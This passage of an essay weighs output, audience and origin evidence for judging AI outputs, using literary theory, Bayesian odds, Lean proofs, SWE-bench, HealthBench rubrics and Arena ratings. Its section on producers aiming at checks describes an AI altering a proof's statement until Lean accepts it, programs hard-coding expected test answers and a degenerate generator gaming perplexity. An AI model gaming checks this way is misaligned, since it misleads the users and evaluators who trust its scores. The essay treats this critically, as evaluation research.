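# Which kinds of evidence show that an AI output is good

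## The question and the three kinds of evidence

People use AI systems to produce legal memos, computer programs, mathematical proofs, medical advice and short stories, and somebody has to decide whether each result is good. The evidence for that decision comes from the output itself, from the people who respond to it, and from whatever produced it. These three kinds of evidence can conflict. Suppose a junior lawyer has a language model (a program that produces text) draft a memo on whether a client can leave a commercial lease early. The memo meets the firm's checklist, which requires a clear question, an answer, the relevant statute, at least three cases and a paragraph on the landlord's best argument. The partner who reads it likes it. But a colleague who reviewed the model's last fifty lease memos found that thirty relied on law that had since changed.

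The checklist result is the most certain of these facts. It establishes that the memo has three cases in it, but the checklist didn't cover whether those cases are still good law. The partner's approval suggests that the memo is clear and that she saw nothing wrong in it. Her approval is fairly good evidence if she knows the law on leases, but weak evidence if she wanted the memo because she doesn't. We can learn from the record how often the model gets this sort of memo wrong, but we would have to check this memo itself to find out whether it is one of them.

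Output evidence is what someone can find by examining the output itself, such as a passed test, a checked fact or a met criterion. Audience evidence is how people respond to an output, such as ratings, choices between two outputs or continued use. Origin evidence is who or what produced the output, by what process and with what track record. If the partner writes "I like it" in the margin, that is audience evidence, but if she writes that the Court of Appeal overruled the second case, that is output evidence because anyone can check it. A log of the model's searches in a case database is origin evidence even if it is attached to the memo, because it concerns the process.

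### Making good and indicating good

Some facts about an output are part of what makes it good, and others only indicate that it is. On most views, a reader's enjoyment of a short story is part of what makes the story good, since stories are largely meant to be enjoyed. A mathematician's enjoyment of a proof may be a sign that the proof is valid, because experienced mathematicians tend to feel uneasy about arguments with gaps, but its validity depends only on whether each line follows from earlier ones.

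The same distinction applies to other outputs. A sorting program is good because it sorts any list a user gives it, and its success on twenty test lists is only evidence that it does. Reassurance may be part of what a frightened patient needed from medical advice, but it is no evidence that the dose is right. An output's origin can also make it good. For example, a well-written witness statement is worthless if the witness didn't make it.

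If we confuse evidence that an output is good with what makes it good, we can't recognize when the evidence is misleading. For example, a law firm that defines a good memo as one the partner approves can't call a memo bad if everybody approved it and it lost the case.

"Good" also means good for some purpose. Hume argued in *Of the Standard of Taste* that a work is better or worse depending on how well it serves its purpose, and that the purpose of eloquence is to persuade, of history to instruct, and of poetry to please. A one-sided account of the case law would ruin a memo to the partner but might work well enough in a letter to the landlord's lawyers.

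Purposes can also conflict within a single output. The client hopes to hear that he can leave, so "yes" would please him now. The true and complete answer might be twelve pages of qualifications that he will never read, and two lines of advice to negotiate might serve his interests best. Evidence that the memo met one of these aims is not necessarily evidence that it met another, so no one can say whether the memo is good without first picking a purpose. Anyone who writes a checklist or words a rating question picks one, often without noticing.

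### The intentional and affective fallacies

Literary critics argued over much the same sources of evidence in the mid-twentieth century. In *The Intentional Fallacy*, Wimsatt and Beardsley (1946) held that the author's intention is "neither available nor desirable" as a standard for judging the success of a literary work. They argued that it is unavailable because, if the poet did what he set out to do, readers can see his intention in the poem without his letters, and if he failed, the letters are evidence of an intention that is not in the poem.

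Wimsatt and Beardsley argued that intention is an undesirable standard for judging a poem in a reply to the critic Ananda Coomaraswamy, who thought that artistic criticism concerns only whether the artist achieved what he intended. Coomaraswamy's own example was a skilful murder, which also goes to plan, so comparing plan with result cannot distinguish it from a skilful poem. Wimsatt and Beardsley wanted a criticism that could. They wrote that judging a poem is "like judging a pudding or a machine" in that one demands that it work.

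Wimsatt and Beardsley also sorted the evidence about what a poem means into three kinds. Internal evidence comes from the words, the grammar, the dictionary and the wider language, and so is public. External evidence comes from journals, letters or reported conversations about how or why the poet wrote. An intermediate kind concerns the poet's character and the private meanings he attached to words. They used a line by John Donne, "Moving of th'earth brings harmes and feares", to show how accurate facts about an author can support a plausible reading that the words don't support. A scholar who knew of Donne's interest in the new astronomy had read the line as a reference to the earth's motion around the sun. Wimsatt and Beardsley argued from the text that this motion is smooth and never stops, whereas the men in Donne's next line look back on the event and reckon "what it did and meant",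 which fits an earthquake.

Less of this applies to a legal memo than it might seem. Wimsatt and Beardsley exempted "practical messages", which in their view succeed if and only if the reader correctly infers the intention, and a memo is a practical message. They also objected specifically to using intention as the standard for a poem's success. Someone can agree with them and still think that facts about a poet indicate how good the poem is likely to be. Wimsatt and Beardsley allowed that biography can be evidence of what a poet's words mean, and they did not discuss track records.

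T. S. Eliot supplied notes to *The Waste Land*, and such notes seem to carry the author's authority. Wimsatt and Beardsley thought that a critic should judge them like any other part of the composition. Similarly, if a model adds a line at the foot of a memo saying that it verified every citation, that line is more text from the same source and needs the same check as the rest of the memo.

In *The Affective Fallacy* (1949), Wimsatt and Beardsley turned from the author to the reader and objected to confusing a poem with its results, "what it is and what it does". They thought that critics who judge a poem by its psychological effects end in impressionism and relativism. Nobody can refute a reader who reports vivid images or intense feelings, they argued, and an objective critic can do nothing with the report. But they conceded that the more specific an account of an emotion is, the closer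 it comes to an account of the reasons for it, which lie in the poem, and the better it predicts what other informed readers will feel. By that measure, a rating of "four stars" is nearly useless, while a second reader can check a comment like "I got lost where the memo uses *term* in two senses". They were considering what a critic can do with one reader's report, however, and whether a thousand vague reports are informative in aggregate is a separate question.

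According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Beardsley's Aesthetics*, Beardsley believed that criticism could amount to knowledge. He excluded both author and reader because he wanted critics to have an object they could examine in its own right. He later saw much to be said for defining art by the artist's intention, but that definition concerns what counts as art and leaves open what makes art good.

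### Replies from the reader's side and the author's side

Stanley Fish, a leading reader-response critic (a critic who studies a text through the experience of reading it), thought that the attack on the affective fallacy defined response too narrowly. Culler, in *Deconstruction*, quotes him as including "all the precise mental operations involved in reading", among them making judgments, regretting them and following logical sequences. On this account, a reader who notices that page four of the memo contradicts page two is responding to it. Audience evidence can therefore include much more than reports of emotion.

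Fish described his method as "oriented away from evaluation and toward description". Mailloux (1976) quotes and disputes this in *Evaluation and Reader Response Criticism*, arguing that values still enter the method, for instance through Fish's "informed reader", whose experience of a sentence Fish called better than that of less-informed readers. Mailloux seems right. If some people's responses count for more than others', the difference needs explaining, and for a memo the explanation will have to mention getting things right.

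Fish (1976), in *Interpreting the Variorum*, went further and denied that a text has formal features independently of anyone's reading. His best-known support for a view of this kind is a classroom story from 1971. He had left a reading assignment, a column of linguists' surnames, on the blackboard. Before his next class, on seventeenth-century religious verse, he drew a frame around the names and wrote "p. 43" at the top. He then told the students that it was a religious poem. They interpreted it easily, reading Jacobs as Jacob's ladder, Rosenbaum as a rose tree and so the Virgin Mary, and Thorne as the crown of thorns. One student counted letters and found that the most prominent were S, O and N.

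The story shows that what examiners find in a text can depend on what they have been told it is, so beliefs about origin can affect output evidence. But it supports less than Fish wanted. He tested one class, which was trained in this kind of reading and took its own teacher's word. He asked the students what the poem meant, but never whether it was good. He also reports that "Hayes" was the hardest name to fit in, which suggests that the words on the board constrained the interpretation somewhat. Fish wrote that his approach relieved him of "the obligation to be right", but a lawyer still has that obligation.

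E. D. Hirsch, the best-known defender of intentionalism, objected that a text means what its author meant. In a passage that Public Discourse quotes, he argued that a text must represent somebody's meaning, "if not the author's, then the critic's". Gordon (1980) reports his broader claim that nobody can deduce a norm for interpretation from the text, so people have to choose one, most often the author's intention.

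Hirsch was mainly defending a view about meaning, but his claim about norms also applies to quality, and it is probably the most damaging objection to judging an output on its own. The firm's checklist, for example, is not in the memo, so someone had to bring it. For an AI output, the natural source of a norm is what the person making the request intended, whether or not the model has intentions. The junior lawyer wanted to know whether the client could leave the lease, so even a faultless essay on the history of leases would not have given her what she needed.

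### Hume's qualified judges

This leaves open whose response should count, a question Hume addressed two centuries earlier. He granted that people's sentiments about beauty differ and that no sentiment is false in the way an opinion can be. But he observed that nobody pays attention to a critic who ranks the minor poet John Ogilby level with Milton. His solution was to count only the responses of true judges, who have strong sense, delicate sentiment, practice, experience of comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. He took their joint verdict as the standard of taste.

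Each requirement guards against a particular way of judging badly. A critic without delicacy notices only the more obvious qualities of a work, and one who has compared few works admires trivial merits. Practice includes going over the same work more than once, because florid, superficial beauty can please at first but soon become tiresome. This is a reason to be cautious about ratings that people give after a single quick read.

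Hume illustrated delicacy of taste with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste wine from a cask. Both call it good, but one detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron, and the company laughs at them. When the cask is empty, they find an old key on a leather thong at the bottom. The tasters' verdicts were audience evidence, and the key was output evidence that showed which audience to trust. Hume added that their taste would have been just as delicate if nobody had emptied the cask, but harder to prove. Many AI outputs can't be checked in this way, or can't be checked in time.

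An old objection is that the account is circular, because good works are the ones true critics endorse and true critics are the ones who endorse good works. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics*, more recent commentators see a regress instead. The five requirements identify judges without looking at their verdicts, but then somebody has to judge whether a critic's responses are delicate enough, and so on. Hume answered that these are questions of fact, which people can argue over like any other. That answer works better for memos than for poems, because a firm can test a lawyer on memos whose errors it already knows. For poetry, Hume relied heavily on the test of time, pointing out that Homer pleased Athens and Rome and still pleased Paris and London.

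He also accepted that some disagreement doesn't come from poor judgment. The same reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. If two qualified readers of an AI-written story differ in this way, adding more readers will only show how common each temperament is on the panel, not which of the two was right.

### Odds and screening off

Distrust of evidence about authors is related to the genetic fallacy, the mistake of treating a claim's source as if it settled whether the claim is true. Examples are "A machine wrote this memo, so it is wrong" and "A famous firm wrote it, so it is right". The source alone doesn't establish either conclusion, but it can still be evidence. A stopped clock is correct twice a day, yet nobody who knows it has stopped should set a watch by it. Similarly, the model's record affects how probable it is that the memo is sound, and anyone can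 still check the memo itself. Origin counts as evidence as long as some sources produce good outputs more often than others.

How much a piece of evidence counts depends on its likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if the output is good than if it is not. The rule for using it is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

where the prior odds are the odds that the output is good before the evidence comes in, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. Twenty of the model's last fifty lease memos were sound, which gives prior odds of 20 to 30, or 2 to 3. Suppose that 90 per cent of sound memos pass the checklist and 30 per cent of unsound ones do. The likelihood ratio of a pass is then 3, and the posterior odds are 2 to 1, a probability of about 67 per cent. Had the memo come from a model whose lease memos are sound nine times in ten, the same pass would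 have moved the odds from 9 to 1 up to 27 to 1, or about 96 per cent.

We can treat the partner's approval the same way. If she approves 80 per cent of sound memos and 64 per cent of unsound ones, her approval has a likelihood ratio of 1.25. It raises the odds that the first model's memo is sound from 2:1 to 2.5:1, a probability of about 71 per cent. But multiplying the ratios assumes that passing the checklist doesn't make her more likely to approve a sound memo, or an unsound one. If she liked the memo only because she saw the pass mark on the cover sheet, her approval adds no evidence beyond the pass itself, and the odds stay at 2:1.

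In that case the checklist result *screens off* her approval. One piece of evidence screens off another when knowing the first means the second adds no information about quality. A full check of the memo by a competent property lawyer would come close to screening off the model's record, because the record mattered mainly as a warning about errors the lawyer has now looked for. A checklist that only counts cases checks far less, so the poor record still lowered the odds after the memo passed. People disagree about whether the text of an output can ever screen off its origin completely, and few readers check everything in a text.

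## Proofs, tests, fact checks and rubrics applied to the output

Nearly every check people run on an AI output is partial, though a complete check would settle most questions about the output's quality. Formal proofs settle the most, followed by tests that run a program, fact checks against sources, rubrics (lists of criteria with points) and statistical measures of text. This order depends on how closely what is checked matches what makes the output good. A proof is valid exactly when its steps are valid, while the number of repeated phrases in a short story is only loosely related to the story's quality.

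### Formal proofs

Mathematicians normally check a proof by reading it, which is slow and requires specialists. In February 2026, OpenAI ran a model on ten research-level problems from a challenge called First Proof. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that correctness in such work is hard to establish without expert review.

A proof assistant is a program that does the line-by-line part of this review. In Lean, a widely used one, an author writes a statement in code and then a proof of it. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that a formal proof reduces every line of argument to steps so basic that a computer can verify each one. Lean rejects the file if any step doesn't follow. An author can still cheat by adding an assumption as an extra axiom, or by writing "sorry", a keyword that makes Lean accept a gap. Anyone relying on a Lean proof should check for both.

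A pass in Lean means that the code proves the statement at the top of the file. Somebody still has to confirm that this statement is the real problem, as Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* points out. Suppose a mathematician wants to prove that every number of a certain kind has some property, but defines that kind incorrectly, so that no number belongs to it. Lean will accept a very short proof, because anything is true of all the members of an empty class. She will have a valid proof but will have learned nothing about the numbers she had in mind.

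When an AI system translates a written proof into Lean (autoformalization), the Lean proof can be valid even if the written proof is wrong. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked a chatbot to write in Lean an argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The theorem is true, but the user's argument factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the expression equals 1 and the product equals −1. The chatbot returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), instead of the user's.

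A much larger proof had a similar problem. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and released Lean code alongside the paper. Bastounis and colleagues found that the code and the paper don't match. In one lemma, the paper bounds the first *m* derivatives of a solution using *m* + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean result needs *m* + 5, so it is weaker, and its proof sums a different series. The Lean version of a bound involving pressure also contains a quantity that the paper's version lacks, and the arguments for the two bounds differ.

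Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks that the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says that its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, the theorem is proved, but a referee still needs to check the paper that mathematicians are trying to learn from.

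Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop), which no algorithm can solve. That result covers every possible text, so it doesn't establish how often translation goes wrong in practice. The practical record is mixed. Meta claimed in a May 2026 paper to have formalized 26 textbooks, but Quanta Magazine describes the paper as riddled with errors. Independent experts were satisfied, however, with the startup Axiom Math's formalization of the classification of finite simple groups, a proof that runs to tens of thousands of pages. Axiom says it found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers along the way, so formal checking can also catch mistakes that human referees miss.

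### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced, and mathematicians had to work out which to believe. The manuscripts address 372 of the about 4,000 open problems OpenAI had posed to the model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 42 per cent of the manuscripts came with a complete Lean certificate, but that four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI warned that some of the unformalized results could contain issues, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

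OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of their release. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. thezvi (2026) notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the three came from a cluster without Lean proofs. One would expect to find such an error there, but the three papers count as a single case because they share one mistake. OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts, repairing proofs and correcting claims, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in frontier mathematics.

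Those seventeen manuscripts are 2.4 per cent of the release, but this is a poor estimate of the error rate because few people had read the rest. Kevin Buzzard, a specialist in formal proof at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field, number theory. He thought seven were relevant and found that only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). He expected acceptance to take time. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or fixable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the proofs that nobody has verified in Lean, which are more than half, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

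The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is probably the result with the strongest support. The Riemann hypothesis concerns where the zeta function equals zero, and so how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The manuscript shows that none of these zeros has a real part above 7/8, whereas the full hypothesis would lower that limit to 1/2. Leech and colleagues point out that the result's formal statement is only nine lines long and takes the definition of the zeta function from Lean's standard mathematical library, which leaves "little room for rigging". Somebody outside OpenAI has replicated the Lean check. Human experts have also worked through the argument, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), and that sets it apart from other recent AI proofs.

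Other results are much harder to assess. One manuscript contains a 62-page argument that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. The argument relies on two other results from the same release, and nobody had confirmed either one when Leech and colleagues wrote. Even a reader who found no fault in the 62 pages would therefore not know whether the theorem is true. Mathematicians have neither confirmed nor rejected the results in most of the 722 manuscripts.

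Lean also doesn't check whether people can understand a proof or whether it credits earlier work. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented an earlier batch of results, each with a Lean certificate. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from the recent literature without properly citing them. If they are right, those two proofs are less original than OpenAI suggested, even if they are valid.

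In November, the gap between checking a proof and understanding it widened. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude, written as 17 million lines of Lean with no traditional paper. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, independent mathematicians ran several proof-checkers on it and confirmed every step. The article concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had bugs, but it could also fail if the Lean statement doesn't express the hypothesis correctly, and at first nobody outside the project had reported checking that. Dagens PS's *AI-beviset för Riemannhypotesen håller* reports that two organizations that support Lean and its library have since declared full confidence that the proof is correct, which presumably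 covers the statement too. Yet Alpöge admits that he doesn't fully understand the argument, and so far the proof does little to help mathematicians see why the hypothesis is true.

### Tests for code

Most programs don't have a formal proof, so people test them. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A bad program can pass because tests can't cover every possible input, such as every list that a sorting program might receive. A good program can also fail if the test checks for something that the task didn't require. For example, if the task is to reject dates in the past and the test checks for the exact message "Invalid date", a program that replies "This date has passed" fails even though it does what the user asked.

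Tests that reject correct solutions turned out to be common in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from real open-source projects that AI companies used for years to compare their models. A model succeeds on a task if its change to the code passes the project's tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these tasks, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4 per cent had tests that reject correct solutions, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That rate can't be extended to the whole set, because tasks that models often fail are more likely to have bad tests. But even if the other 362 tasks all had sound tests, about 16 per cent of the benchmark's tasks would be faulty.

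The audit also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. A model that remembers a solution can pass the tests without being able to solve new problems. OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type, again found tests that reject correct solutions.

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, studied the opposite error in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). It asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 AI-written changes for three of the SWE-bench projects. METR estimated that maintainers would reject about half of the changes that pass the tests. This estimate is adjusted for noise in the maintainers' judgment, since they accepted only about two-thirds of the human-written changes that their projects had adopted.

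An earlier METR study, from 2025, found a wider gap in a smaller sample. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38 per cent of 18 tasks, but METR's reviewers judged none of its changes ready to use as they stood. Both studies used models that companies have since replaced, so the rates may be different now. The reason for the gap is likely to remain, though. Tests check what the code does, but maintainers also care whether other people can read and extend it, so they reject some working changes for missing documentation or the wrong style.

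### Fact checks against sources

A checker can test prose by comparing each claim with a source. *FActScore*, by Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), splits a text into short statements that each contain one fact and reports the share that a chosen source supports.

The share of correct claims gives every claim equal weight. If the lease memo makes ten claims about the law and nine are correct, it scores 90 per cent, even if the tenth relies on the overruled case on which the whole argument depends. A memo that leaves out an important statute can score 100 per cent, because the score covers only the claims the memo makes. The score also doesn't measure reasoning, so a memo can report every case correctly and still draw a conclusion that doesn't follow from them.

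A fact check can repeat the errors of its sources. Suppose an AI-written summary of the coverage of the 722 manuscripts states that outside experts found the error behind the three withdrawals. The claim passes against Infobae's report of 29 November, which says that experts detected it. But it fails against Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, which reports OpenAI's claim that it found the problems in an internal audit. Sources also differ on the share of results with Lean proofs. Leech and colleagues put it at 42 per cent and Quanta Magazine at about a third, though some of that difference may come from what each of them counted. A checker who consults only one source will be equally confident whichever verdict it supports, so a record of the check is more useful if it names the source for each verdict.

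### Rubrics

A rubric covers qualities of an answer that can't be judged by checking single facts. It breaks these qualities into criteria, each worth a number of points, and the answer's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets. Negative points penalize faults, so an answer can't earn a high score simply by including everything.

Suppose a user asks whether her father can take ibuprofen for a headache he has had for two days. She says he is 74 and takes the blood thinner warfarin. Answer A reads: "No. Ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding. Paracetamol is usually safer. If the headache becomes severe or he seems confused, call an ambulance." Answer B reads: "He should avoid ibuprofen, because it makes bleeding more likely with warfarin. Paracetamol is usually safer, but regular doses can raise his INR. Has he had a fall in the past few weeks?"

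| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises against ibuprofen because of bleeding | +5 | 5 | 5 |
| Suggests a safer painkiller | +3 | 3 | 3 |
| Names a warning sign that needs urgent care | +4 | 4 | 0 |
| Uses a medical abbreviation without explaining it | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Total | | 12 | 5 |

An answer can earn at most 12 points, so A scores 100 per cent and B scores 42 per cent. But the rubric gives B no credit for asking about a fall. In an older person on warfarin, even a minor fall can cause slow bleeding around the brain, and a headache weeks later may be the first sign. That question could therefore matter more than anything in A. Adding 4 points for it would raise the maximum to 16 and change the scores to 75 per cent for A and 56 per cent for B.

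HealthBench, which Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2025, applies the same method on a large scale. For this benchmark, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 different criteria for 5,000 health conversations. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. An answer's score is the total for the criteria it meets, divided by the maximum it could have earned. Because the physicians wrote criteria for each conversation, they could include details that matter only there, such as the interaction between two particular drugs.

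Because the criteria are so detailed, fewer people have vetted each one. A smaller version of HealthBench uses 34 criteria that apply across many conversations and that physicians validated by consensus. Most of the criteria written for a single conversation haven't been validated this way, so a gap like the missing question about a fall could easily go unnoticed. AI models also decide whether an answer meets each criterion, which adds another source of error. And agreement that a criterion is sensible is weaker than evidence that answers with more points are better for patients. Getting that evidence would require comparing the scores with something outside the rubric, such as which answer experts prefer or what happens to patients.

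### Statistical measures of text

Statistical measures require no judgment about a particular output. A program computes a number from the words, such as how many word sequences a translation shares with a human translation. This measure, BLEU, dates from 2002 and is still widely used. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025. About 95 per cent of the papers used automatic metrics. Researchers often used general-purpose metrics as a stand-in for quality, without specifying which aspect of the text they were meant to measure. The extracted answers on whether a paper used automatic metrics matched those of human readers for about three-quarters of a sample of 110 papers. Agreement was much higher among the papers that both had classed as being about text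 generation.

Creativity is hard to assess with such measures. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected 100 human stories and 100 stories from five language models. People rated the stories on eleven qualities, including originality, surprise and creativity, without knowing who or what had written them. The researchers then compared the ratings with seven automatic metrics. Some measure how varied the vocabulary is, how much the sentences differ in meaning, or how often the same grammatical patterns recur.

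Most correlations between the metrics and human ratings were between −0.2 and 0.2, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The Creativity Index, which scores text lower the more derivative it is, had a correlation of 0.07 with human ratings of creativity. The strongest positive correlation was 0.29, between repetitive grammar and how elaborate readers found a story. Tutone and colleagues suggest this is because descriptive writing often repeats sentence structures. The metrics may still measure something of value, because human ratings are imperfect too, and no metric can closely match readers who disagree among themselves. But this study found almost no evidence that the metrics track creativity, and anyone who reports one as a creativity score needs such evidence.

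One of the seven metrics was perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. The model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) given the tokens before it, and for a text of *L* tokens

perplexity = exp(−(1/*L*) × the sum of the log probabilities)

A perplexity of 20 is equivalent to choosing among 20 equally likely tokens at every step. Diffusion language models revise many parts of a text at once instead of writing from left to right. Researchers who study them usually can't compute how probable real text is under their own model, so they generate text with it and compute that text's perplexity under an older model, typically GPT-2. They call this generative perplexity and treat lower values as better.

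Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, show what is wrong with this. The logarithm of generative perplexity, multiplied by the length of the text, is the sum of two quantities:

*H*(*G*) + *D*(*G*‖*R*)

The score depends on how diverse the output of the generator *G* is and how far that output departs from the scoring model *R*. The score can therefore improve because the generator has become more like the scoring model, or simply because its output has become less varied. The best possible score goes to a generator that always produces the one text to which the scoring model assigns the highest probability.

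Because of this danger, researchers usually also report how varied the words are within each sample. Franca and Tong built a generator that passes both checks without any training. It lists the 400 most common tokens in a collection of web pages, in order of frequency, and repeats the list until the text is long enough. The result is the same gibberish every time. Its generative perplexity is 19.6, slightly better than the 20.7 of Plaid, a trained diffusion model, and not far from the 17.1 of real web text. Its word variety is higher than that of either. Its perplexity is presumably low because a model that has seen the list once can predict the next repetition. MAUVE, a metric that compares a whole set of samples with real text, detects the problem, giving the gibberish 0.004 out of 1 and Plaid 0.896.

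### When the producer aims at the check

Franca and Tong set out to fool the metric, but a check can lose its value even when nobody intends to cheat. This happens when the person or system producing the output aims to pass the check and passing is easier than producing good work. A program can return the expected answers to known tests without solving the general problem. An answer to the warfarin question can list twenty warning signs just to include the one in the rubric. In formal mathematics, getting an invalid step past the proof checker is close to impossible, but an AI system that has to produce code that compiles can change the argument, or even the statement being proved, until the code compiles.

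In the earlier example, a pass on the firm's checklist raised the probability that the lease memo was sound from 40 to 67 per cent. Suppose the firm now gives the model the checklist before it writes, and 80 per cent of unsound memos pass instead of 30 per cent, while 90 per cent of sound ones still do. The likelihood ratio falls from 3 to 1.125, and a pass raises the probability to only about 43 per cent. The checklist is unchanged, and the partner cannot tell from the pass mark that it is now weaker evidence.

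Keeping some tests or criteria secret makes it harder for a producer to tailor its output to them. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in them. If the tests in SWE-bench Verified had been private, only their owner could have discovered that they were rejecting correct solutions.

### Whether output evidence is objective

People often call this kind of evidence objective, and it is in the sense that two people who run the same Lean file or the same tests will normally get the same result, whatever they think of the author. But somebody chose the statement to prove, the tests, the sources and the criteria, and the output doesn't determine those choices. Hirsch makes the same point about norms.

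The choice of weights can decide which answer wins. In the warfarin rubric, adding 4 points for the question about a fall left answer A ahead. A physician who had seen several such patients might have given the question 12 points, and then B would have won by 71 per cent to 50. Both versions are equally precise, and we can't use arithmetic to determine which weight is right. A rubric score therefore partly reflects what the rubric's author thinks matters.

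The best reply is that people can inspect and correct explicit criteria. Bastounis and colleagues could point to the extra derivative because OpenAI had published both the paper and the code. The auditors of SWE-bench Verified could read a test and report that it required something that the task description left out. A partner who says only that she doesn't like a memo gives her colleagues much less to check. The reply seems right to me, but it depends on people having access to the material and on somebody checking it. OpenAI says that its model has proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically well founded. Hindustan Times reports that the company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, so nobody else can check it.

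The amount of human work needed to trust a result also varies widely. For the quasi-Riemann result, a number theorist has to read nine lines of Lean and know the definitions behind them, and the computer checks the rest. Trusting a HealthBench score to the same degree would require someone to go through thousands of criteria and decide whether each deserves its points, and two physicians who did so would not always agree.

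## How ratings and preferences become quality scores

Whoever writes a rubric has to decide in advance what a good answer contains. A company can avoid that work by showing people answers and recording how they respond. For example, on Arena, a website formerly called LMArena and before that Chatbot Arena, anyone can put a question to two anonymous AI models and vote for the better answer. Arena claims more than 10 million monthly users, 700 million conversations and 82 million votes. It uses the votes to publish a ranked list of models, each with a score. But each vote is only one person's choice on one question, so turning votes into a score for a model requires several assumptions.

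### Stars, thumbs, choices and usage

Suppose the daughter who asked about ibuprofen and warfarin gives the answer four stars out of five. Her rating records her opinion of that answer alone. But people use scales differently, so her four stars may express the same opinion as another user's three. Analysts can avoid this problem by comparing only ratings from the same person. They can do less about people who don't rate at all, many of whom probably have mild opinions.

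A thumbs up or down takes less effort, but it can't separate a good answer from an excellent one. It also misses many failures, because it mostly captures faults that users notice and bother to report. A user who doesn't notice that an answer gives the wrong dose has no reason to press thumbs down, and one who gives up and closes the window leaves no rating.

A pairwise preference avoids the problem of scales, because the user only has to say which of two answers is better. But the better answer may still be bad. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a site where clinicians compare models on their own medical questions. One user, asked to choose between two readings of a microscope image, commented "Both are wrong". MedArena has a "neither" button for such cases, but a plain choice between A and B would have recorded a win for one of them. Preference data may also leave out people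 who can't decide. In one type of comparison, Arena discards the session if the user skips the vote.

Usage data records what people do with an output, such as downloading a file, asking again or coming back the next day. It includes people who never rate anything, but it is harder to interpret. A lawyer may keep using a poor system because her firm has paid for it, and the data leaves out people who stopped using the system or never tried it. In June 2026 Arena launched a leaderboard for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps) based on signals such as downloads, retries and signs of disapproval. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), one measure gave models credit for fixing a mistake after the user corrected them, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit, and one that got everything right the first time earned none. Arena changed the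 measure in September.

All four methods usually leave out people who are affected by an answer but never see it. For example, the daughter can rate the advice about the tablets her father will take, but he isn't asked to rate it.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The obvious way to rank models is to count how often each one wins. But a model that has mostly faced weak opponents will then look better than it is. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, corrects for this. It gives each model a score and assumes that the probability of winning depends only on the gap between two scores. If *a* and *b* are the scores of A and B, then

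P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* − *b*)))

The gap between two models' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that one beats the other, so equal scores give each a 50 per cent chance. If model A wins 75 per cent of its comparisons with model B, the odds are 3 to 1, and A's score is higher by the natural logarithm of 3, or 1.10. If B also beats a third model, C, 75 per cent of the time, A's score is 2.20 higher than C's. That gives A a 90 per cent chance of beating C, even if nobody has compared the two. With hundreds of models, a computer searches for the scores that make the whole record of votes most probable.

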